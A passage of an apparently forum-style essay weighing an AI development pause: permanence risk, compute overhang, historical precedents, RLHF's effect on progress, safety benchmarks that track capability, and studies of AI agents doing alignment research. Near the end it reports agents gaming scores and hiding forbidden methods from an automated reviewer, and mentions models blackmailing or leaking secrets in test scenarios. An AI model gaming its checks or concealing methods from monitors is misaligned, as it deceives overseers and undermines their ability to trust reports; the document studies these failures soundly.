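Some supporters of AI worry most about the permission window, because they fear it could close for good. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, makes an economic argument that it could. The post attributes AI progress to cheaper chips and rising investment. Chips get cheaper over the long run. Investment drives progress in the short run, and it depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment.

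If a pause broke that momentum, wolajacy argues, it would be hard to regain, because investors would know that governments could stop the industry again. A pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress in which only cheaper chips moved the field forward.

As evidence that markets panic easily, wolajacy mentions a recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who had left the company amid a scandal. According to *The trigger, and the rescue* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after pressure from President Trump, and the shares rose 31 percent in a day. So confidence can return very quickly when a powerful government wants it to. But a government that had ordered the pause would be less likely to intervene to restore it.

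Bostrom is more concerned about politics. He fears that a pause people agreed to as a brief measure could become a permanent ban. Officials might also keep postponing the launch, like someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are still to come, so another delay seems sensible.

Competition would probably end this procrastination, since somebody else would launch first. But there might be no competitor if a single developer were dominant, or if an international body controlled the launch date.

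The risk therefore depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company stops on its own, the pause lasts only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He considers a strictly enforced worldwide ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. The pauses that do most to stop a race are also the most likely to outlast their purpose.

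A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let p₀ be the launch risk today, p₁ the launch risk after a pause, and q the chance that the pause becomes permanent. If a permanent stop is as bad as a catastrophe, and we ignore deaths during the wait, pausing raises the chance of success as long as

q < (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

If a pause would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, it is worthwhile when the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. If it would cut the risk from 50 to 25 percent, the limit is 33 percent. But if the risk is only 5 percent and the pause would halve it, a 3 percent chance of it becoming permanent is enough to make the pause a mistake. People who think AI is fairly safe should therefore worry much more about a pause becoming permanent than people who think AI is very dangerous.

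These limits are too strict for anyone who thinks a permanent stop would be better than a catastrophe. People living under a ban would still have children, ordinary medicine and whatever other technologies they invented. If that future were worth half as much as success, the 11 percent limit would rise to 25 percent. wolajacy calls never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk, and most of the disagreement may be over that judgement.

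### Would anyone forget how to build it?

One reply is that people are unlikely to forget a valuable technology. The papers, the code and many of the engineers would survive a pause, and sick people would still want cures. Starting again would also get cheaper. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

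If that continued, a training run that costs $10 billion at the start of a pause would cost about $625 million ten years later and $39 million twenty years later, even without better algorithms. At that price, one rich sponsor could pay for it even if stock market investors were nervous. An AI winter may leave only cheaper chips, as wolajacy says, but they would probably be enough to end it within a generation.

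A permanent stop would therefore need someone to keep enforcing it in every country that could build superintelligence, even as breaking the ban got cheaper every year. That is a lot to assume, though it is more plausible if a world government, or something close to one, enforces the ban. This is also the case that worries Bostrom most.

The reply has a weakness too, because people can remember how to do something and still not do it if it is illegal, too expensive or disreputable. English investors apparently ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. So the reply holds only if somebody with enough money will also have permission, or be able to act without it.

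### What happened to other technologies

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, and it began to relax them in 1979. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

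So a pause can be short and leave a technology's future intact. As in AI today, some of the people who called for the 1974 pause were leaders in the field. But biotechnology was barely an industry then, and most of the scientists depended on government grants. They could also restart an experiment cheaply. Their fears turned out to be largely unfounded, which made it easy to relax the rules. If alignment is as hard as Soares expects, an AI pause would be harder to end.

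**Nuclear power.** American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but orders collapsed as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made a revival much less likely. After 1978, the American regulator did not authorise construction of another reactor until 2012. The first two it approved that year, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. One reason for the delay and extra cost was that American companies and workers had little recent experience of building reactors.

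This is the best evidence for wolajacy's fear. Nuclear power also needs huge investments, a few specialised suppliers and public tolerance, and when it lost these, they didn't return for more than thirty years. But the technology survived. France kept building reactors and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. The owners of Tennessee's half-built Watts Bar 2 reactor stopped work in 1985, resumed in 2007 and opened it in 2016.

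AI would probably be easier to restart than nuclear power. Reactors became more expensive to build in the United States, while chips keep getting cheaper. Countries that gave up on reactors could also get the same electricity from coal and gas. A country that gave up on superintelligence might have no equally good alternative, and would feel more pressure to return to it.

**Human germline editing** changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, an international group of scientists called it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. That month, the US Congress barred regulators from considering applications for such trials. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced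 him to three years in prison in 2019.

A decade after the summit, doctors still had no approved version of the procedure, though American start-ups had begun raising money to develop it. Rules and disapproval held back a technology that many laboratories could use with cheap, widely available tools. This counts against the view that low costs always reopen an opportunity. But few people need the procedure, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Companies also remained free to edit patients' cells, and British regulators approved such a treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023. Demand for superintelligence would be far greater, and one violation of the rules could have far greater consequences than the birth of two children.

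**Artificial intelligence.** AI has been through several "winters", when funding and interest fell. The British government cut funding after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical uses of computers. Neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, were out of favour for much of this time. Researchers published an influential method for training them in 1986, but most of the field adopted neural networks only after 2012, when one trained on two video-game graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

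Researchers still knew about neural networks, but the networks needed more data and computing power, and much of that computing power came from hardware the games industry had developed for other customers. This supports the view that an AI winter would end by itself. But 26 years passed between the training method and the breakthrough. If a similar gap followed an AI pause, humanity could still get the benefits later, while the many people who died before development was permitted again would never get them.

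Four cases are too few to show how often a pause becomes permanent. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so historians may miss many pauses that became permanent. Some of the abandoned projects they find might never have worked. But governments sometimes give up technologies of great military value. They have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

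Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop, offered no profits along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI companies compete with each other and sell products at every stage. A long pause would therefore be harder to start, and less likely to continue by accident, than most of these precedents suggest.

A long pause would almost certainly need both the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the two countries to regulate AI jointly, with a year-by-year account of how events might go up to 2040. Such a plan partly addresses Bostrom's worry, because officials would know what the controls were supposed to achieve, but it can't guarantee that their successors will lift them.

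### The jump at the end of a pause

Even a pause that ends might leave an overhang, as McAleese fears. During the pause, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms, but nobody is allowed to train a larger system with them. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once. Society would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems that would otherwise have come in between.

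Belrose made this one of her main objections to a pause in 2023. Most proposals at the time left chip research alone because chips have so many other uses. At the rate she cites, hardware would be 16 times as fast for the same money after ten years and 256 times after twenty. She thinks the jump when the pause ended could easily add more risk than alignment research during the pause would remove. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage it carefully.

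The size of the jump depends on what keeps improving during the pause. Suppose that before a five-year pause, the effective computing power behind the largest systems (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) quadrupled every year. The table assumes that budgets are the same at the end of the pause as at the start. The two-and-a-half-year doubling time for chips is Belrose's, and the other rates are illustrative.

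| During the five-year pause | Jump when it ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips double every 2.5 years, algorithms stand still | 4 times | 1 year |
| Chips and algorithms both double every 2.5 years | 16 times | 2 years |
| Chips double every 2.5 years, algorithms every year | 128 times | 3.5 years |
| Chips double every 5 years, algorithms every 2.5 years | 8 times | 1.5 years |
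| Algorithms double every 2.5 years, a cap on computing power remains | 4 times | 1 year |

In the second row, the overhang lets developers end the pause with a jump equal to two years of normal progress, but they are still three years behind where they would have been without the pause. Those two years of progress might arrive in a few months, perhaps just as AI systems were about to take over AI research. A pause meant to keep the steering window open could then shorten the window's last stage.

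An overhang and a permanent winter each make the other less likely, though critics of a pause often warn about both. A pause that drove investors away would leave less money and fewer chips available when it ended, while a buildup of cheap chips and good ideas would give somebody a strong reason to start again.

The forum contributor yams, in *yams's shortform*, doubts that the chips would pile up, because AI progress has itself greatly accelerated chip manufacture. Demand from data centres has led companies to try to restart nuclear power plants. A pause would remove much of that demand, so fewer chips would be waiting when it ended.

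This is a good objection to the idea that the current boom in chip production would continue. It is weaker against Belrose's figure, because most of the years from 2006 to 2021 came before the boom, when gamers and other customers paid for much of the progress in graphics chips. If losing AI customers did halve the pace of improvement, the jump in the table would fall from 16 times to 8 times.

A limit on chips or total computing power would shrink the jump more reliably. If regulators capped the computing power used to train any one system, and kept the cap after the pause ended, developers could use cheaper chips to save money but not to build a much larger system. Regulators could then raise the cap in small steps and stop if a new system behaved badly. Only the improvement in algorithms would take effect all at once, as in the last row of the table.

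The cap would also have to cover the use of existing models. Belrose notes that these models perform better on faster hardware, because they can try many ideas and check their own work. A fixed cap gets looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, regulators would have to cut the cap to a sixteenth over ten years to keep capabilities constant.

By then, much smaller machines might be enough. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and no one can control who builds it. Regulators can find a few enormous data centres more easily than millions of ordinary computers, so a cap suits a pause of a few years better than one of several decades.

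## Whether alignment research also speeds up AI

A cap on computing power would probably leave alignment researchers free to work, since the point of a pause is to give them time. But some of what they learn can make AI more capable, and companies could use it as soon as the pause ended. It can therefore be hard to make AI safer without also speeding up its development.

Alignment research can also speed up AI. A model that does what people ask is more useful, so it attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for larger models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may reveal a hidden danger, but it may also show engineers how to build a better model.

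### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The case people argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A language model that has only learned to predict text might respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To teach it to answer, a company shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In a common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

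1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought any simple plan for alignment would involve people judging what an AI does. He expected basic RLHF to fail eventually, since people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm. Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that researchers still needed a working basic version before they could study those failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts.

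He also doubts that his work sped up AI much. Companies could have trained chatbots to imitate good conversations written by people, which he thinks works nearly as well, and someone else would soon have developed RLHF. His wild guess is that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Avoiding RLHF would also have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated what models could do until someone found a way to make them useful.

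Christiano's critics point to ChatGPT. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* estimated that its success had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano gave more credit to OpenAI's decisions to train a conversational assistant for ordinary users and to make it easy for many people to try. He added that few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He also cited comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and the other to imitate highly rated answers, which showed a real but modest gain from RLHF. Other commenters noted that the two models might also have differed in their training data.

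The critic later cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot notorious for threatening its users, as new evidence. Someone outside Microsoft had guessed that it was trained without RLHF. If so, the next best method after RLHF had produced a chatbot the critic considered commercially unviable. This is suggestive, but it depends on a guess about one company's training methods, and a rushed product can fail for many reasons.

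The two sides were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that a rise of this size might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a single year. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. On that view, Christiano's estimate rises to between three and ten weeks, and his single-year estimate to as much as about five weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which an average number of weeks doesn't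 capture well.

Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no lasting benefit either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and differently, matters. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit, so an early start on RLHF helped safety only if alignment researchers made better use of the extra time than companies did. Christiano finds the most compelling argument against his own impact to be that most of the follow-up work did not succeed very well on GPT-3, the model available at the time. Researchers who had the method early could not yet do much with it.

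### Do safety tests measure safety?

RLHF clearly made models more useful. It is harder to say how much safer it made them, because many safety tests also reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this overlap. The title refers to presenting capabilities progress as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separated the models. The capabilities score of model i is

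(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capabilities score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order. The general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the team treated anything below 40 percent as low.

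| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
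| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general ability. Larger models do better on tests of ethical knowledge because they know more about ethics, but this doesn't show that they will act ethically. More capable models were also worse in some respects, since they flattered users more and knew more about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the similar example of GPT-5, which writes far better than GPT-2 but may count as less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help someone design a weapon.

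The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. A model that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also adds a penalty for uncertainty of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

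These results are better evidence about whether capabilities research raises safety scores than about whether alignment research speeds up AI. A correlation across 26 models doesn't show what would happen if a researcher applied a new safety technique to one of them. The share of "around half" also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test used in experiments on supervising AI, and few people would take a high score as proof that a model was safe. But the study helps alignment researchers choose topics. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, researchers can leave it to the companies and work on problems that persist or get worse.

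*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. On one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, the rankings resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that companies releasing a new model often report this version as their only measure of bias. A company could therefore improve its reported bias score just by making its model better at reasoning.

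*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it used, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. The main score had a 76 percent correlation with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had only a 16 percent correlation with MMLU. Whether the benchmark seems to measure capability can therefore depend on which score is used. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get a main score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

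On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. The score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed. More capable models also tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them reasons to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −44 percent. These results call for caution because the sample is small. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models, but it disappeared with 18.

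### The cost of safety training, and who does it

If safety training makes a model less useful, a company has a reason to do less of it. People often call this loss of usefulness an alignment tax. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between an agent's safety scores and its success at 40 retail tasks. But with their sample, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate tax. Their evidence is also indirect, because they compared models from different companies rather than the same model before and after safety training.

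Ren and colleagues come closer to that test. They found that calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to hold conversations. But chat training improves helpfulness as well as safety, so we can't attribute the whole increase to safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made models much less vulnerable than we would expect from greater capability alone. Safety work can therefore achieve something that scaling does not, even if some of it also improves the product.

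How much alignment research speeds up AI depends partly on how many people do it, and public figures are of little help in estimating that number. For example, the estimate of how Anthropic splits its compute spending doesn't separate safety from capabilities. Christiano argues that alignment researchers speed up AI only slightly because they are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up.

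Whether adding alignment researchers speeds up AI depends partly on where they come from. Suppose a field has 95 capabilities researchers, who each add one unit of capabilities progress a year, and five alignment researchers, who each add a quarter of a unit. Together they add 96.25 units a year. If 25 people move from capabilities to alignment, the total falls to 77.5 units, about 19 percent less. If 25 new alignment researchers join from outside the field instead, it rises to 102.5 units, about 6 percent more.

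So a company can slow AI by moving its staff to alignment, even though their new work somewhat advances capabilities. A charity that trains new alignment researchers may speed AI up a little. The example assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The effects would be smaller if each additional researcher contributed less than the last.

### Work that can't be hurried

Soares would object to counting researchers at all if the work that limits progress must be done in sequence. In his toy model, people can finish all the parallel research and still run out of time for the serial research. He considers close observation of existing models the clearest case of parallel work, since many people could study the same artificial mind at once. His main example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds.

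Soares draws his evidence from the history of science, where Einstein, for example, needed years of concentrated thought to develop general relativity. He also thinks that fields often advance by building on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, replaces them with better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a rush of talented people in the last five years won't be enough. He therefore thinks that many people who justify their capabilities work at AI companies by saying it also helps alignment are doing more harm than good.

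A reader asked whether building general AI also requires serial work. If it does, research that helps both fields may speed up only the parallel capabilities work and hardly change when general AI arrives. The reader suspected that Soares would see little serial work left in capabilities, since companies might build general AI by scaling up current methods. His argument is strongest in that case, because almost any improvement to current methods brings the arrival date closer.

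Toby Ord had a different emphasis in 2014, when powerful AI seemed much further away. His paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* starts from what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who works on them early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

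Other kinds of work are more valuable if done early. A movement's direction is easier to change before it has gone the wrong way for years. Early training is useful for more of a person's career, and early recruits have more time to find others. Ord thought that an hour of movement building might well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also thought serial research was a reason to start early, but he was least certain about this because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

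The hundredfold return takes a long time. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, growth worth one hour of work today is worth about 95 hours after 25 years, but only 1.7 after three. Ord assumed 25 to 35 years before most of the danger from AI, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If superintelligence might now be only a few years away, his reasoning favours direct research over recruitment. People who still expect it to take decades have more reason to follow his original advice.

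### What extra time is worth

Christiano agrees with Ord that late safety work is worth more, and uses this to defend some early AI progress. Suppose that improving AI today uses up a year of development but brings dangerous systems only half a year closer, because other steps, such as building chip factories and raising money, still take time. Safety researchers then lose a year of early work and gain half a year of late work. If late work is twice as productive, the gain equals the loss.

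More generally, let s be the part of a lost year that comes back later, and k the productivity of later safety work relative to work now. Faster early progress helps safety if

s × k > 1

Suppose there are ten years before the danger, and each of the first five reduces risk by one percentage point and each of the last five by two. The total reduction is 15 points. If faster progress removes one early year and adds half a late one, the total is still 15 (4 + 11). If each late year reduces risk by three points instead, the same change raises the total from 20 to 20.5. If each late year reduces risk by two points but faster progress adds only a quarter of a late year, the total falls from 15 to 14.5.

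In each of these cases the dangerous systems arrive sooner. This is harmless only if people can do the lost work faster later. If alignment requires steps that must be done in order and take ten years however good the models are, 9.5 years is too short, however productive the last few years are. Soares and Christiano could therefore agree about every number in the formula and still disagree about whether to use it.

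If AI capability doubles every year and a discovery doubles it overnight, all later milestones arrive one year sooner. Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't make even a small step forward now have much larger effects later, though some critics claim it does. The milestones would move further only if the discovery also made later progress faster, for example by attracting investment, as Christiano's critics say ChatGPT did.

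All estimates of how much extra time reduces risk are personal judgements. McAleese guessed that each year of research lowers launch risk by one percentage point. At that rate, losing the one to four weeks of research time that Christiano attributes to ChatGPT's release would add 0.02 to 0.08 points of risk, an expected loss of roughly 1.5 to 6 million lives in a population of eight billion. But 1.2 to 4.8 million people die of all causes in the same number of weeks, and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them. Any risk that RLHF removed would also have to be subtracted.

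A commenter on Soares's essay cared less about the total time than about the time between understanding roughly how to build general AI and having a strong superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of that time might improve the value of the future by 0.5 to 1 percent. Another commenter replied that it was probably negative, since people would build a superintelligence before they understood how it worked.

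Christiano defended RLHF but did not argue for faster AI progress in general. In 2023 he thought faster progress had helped safety until about the time of GPT-3 and had probably become harmful since. He was unsure whether this change had happened yet, because he thought most safety work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

### Does alignment research need the newest models?

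The belief that late work is more valuable assumes that researchers learn much more from advanced models than from weak ones. Some evidence supports this. Researchers can't make much sense of the patterns learned by small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly interpret those in large networks trained on photographs. A weak model may also be unable to deceive its trainers, in which case researchers can't use it to test methods for catching deception.

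Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, points to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and relied on theory and toy problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, later admitted that its main efforts had failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring back those conditions, with plausible ideas becoming accepted because no experiment can refute them.

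Soares draws nearly the opposite lesson. He doubts that people will have many years left once they have the models they want to study, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries and somebody will press on. MIRI's failure counts against relying on theory alone, but it doesn't refute his view, since a small field can fail at a hard theoretical problem that a larger one would eventually solve. Researchers would also still have today's models during a pause, and these are far more informative than anything available before GPT-3.

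The need for good models is also a weaker argument for speed than it first seems. Alignment researchers can learn from a powerful model even if nobody builds a stronger one. Giving outside researchers access to companies' existing systems would improve their experiments without advancing the frontier. Research needs justify building new models only when researchers have learned most of what they can from existing ones, or when the danger they want to study doesn't yet occur in existing models. Bostrom's plan to build quickly and then pause relies on the second reason.

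### Publishing or holding back

A researcher whose result helps both alignment and capabilities still has to decide whether to publish it. In 2018, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless there was a specific reason to release them. Soares later encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

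*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a forum post, argues that this caution has gone too far. Secrecy prevents alignment researchers from learning from each other and keeps their results from the developers of the most powerful systems, who could use them. Promising alignment work will usually be relevant to capabilities, since knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence includes knowing how to build one at all. A rule against anything that might help capabilities could therefore exclude the best ideas. The post quotes someone who worked under MIRI's policy and thought it was too strict because there was too little evidence that sharing would help OpenAI.

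One commenter defended keeping some ideas private. If an important idea is correct, the people building general AI will have to discover it eventually. An alignment researcher can withhold it, continue to think about it, and discuss it openly once someone else publishes it. He considered this a clear win, though he found each decision stressful and never knew whether he had made the right one.

He may underestimate how much working alone slows research. Suppose a line of serial research takes ten years in the open and twelve in private, because fewer people notice mistakes or suggest the next step. Secrecy then helps only if it delays dangerous AI by more than two years. Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT, a product that reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, would have delayed dangerous AI by a few weeks. Withholding a single alignment paper would rarely delay it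 longer. Secrecy would help only if the idea were unusually useful for capabilities, or if the researcher shared it with enough trusted colleagues to avoid most of the lost time.

Past discoveries don't clearly show how much secrecy can delay AI. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step makes it better at hard problems. Critics of Christiano say that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew this trick years before it became famous, and that the gap slowed AI considerably. The reply was that the trick became popular when models were finally good enough to benefit from it, and that engineers at several companies had already thought of it. If that is right, neither publishing the trick earlier nor trying to keep it secret would have changed much.

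The case for withholding a result is strongest when the result would let companies train much better models immediately but would help alignment researchers only a little. A method for detecting deception is close to the opposite. Companies might use it to make their products more reliable, but they also need it to find out whether a model is safe, and outside researchers need to see how it works to look for ways a model could evade it.

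## Experiments with AI systems as alignment researchers

Alignment research has so far moved only as fast as the people doing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI systems could do the work, a company could get more of it done by running more copies on more chips, and it could move chips from capabilities research to alignment far faster than it could retrain its engineers.

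OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less.

AI systems that do research can also work on capabilities, perhaps more easily than on safety. Whether they improve the odds of a good outcome depends on which kind of research they speed up more.

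### Ten failures with a score attached

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, so it is partly a company's evidence about its own model, though the code is public.

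| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
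| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

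The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another, the geometric mean would be 30 percent, while the ordinary average would be 50. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents could not do well by fixing only the easiest test.

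According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

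Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at leading companies might do better with more time, resources and incentives. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while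 the human ideas closed 20 percent on average across six researchers. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20 percent.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the agents also needed expensive chips for training.

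In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But people had already done much of the thinking by choosing the failures, building the benchmarks and writing the papers that the agents read. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one published approach. The paper's title includes the qualifier "well-characterized", which makes it more accurate than the bolder title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because the agents improved behaviour that people had already learned to measure.

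In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation can help align the next. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on a Petri audit of the ten failures, and the final comparison used the same kind of audit. Anthropic's full training also had to deal with many other problems.

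A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In a few cases, agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating but warns that this monitoring might not work with future models.

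### Research without a score

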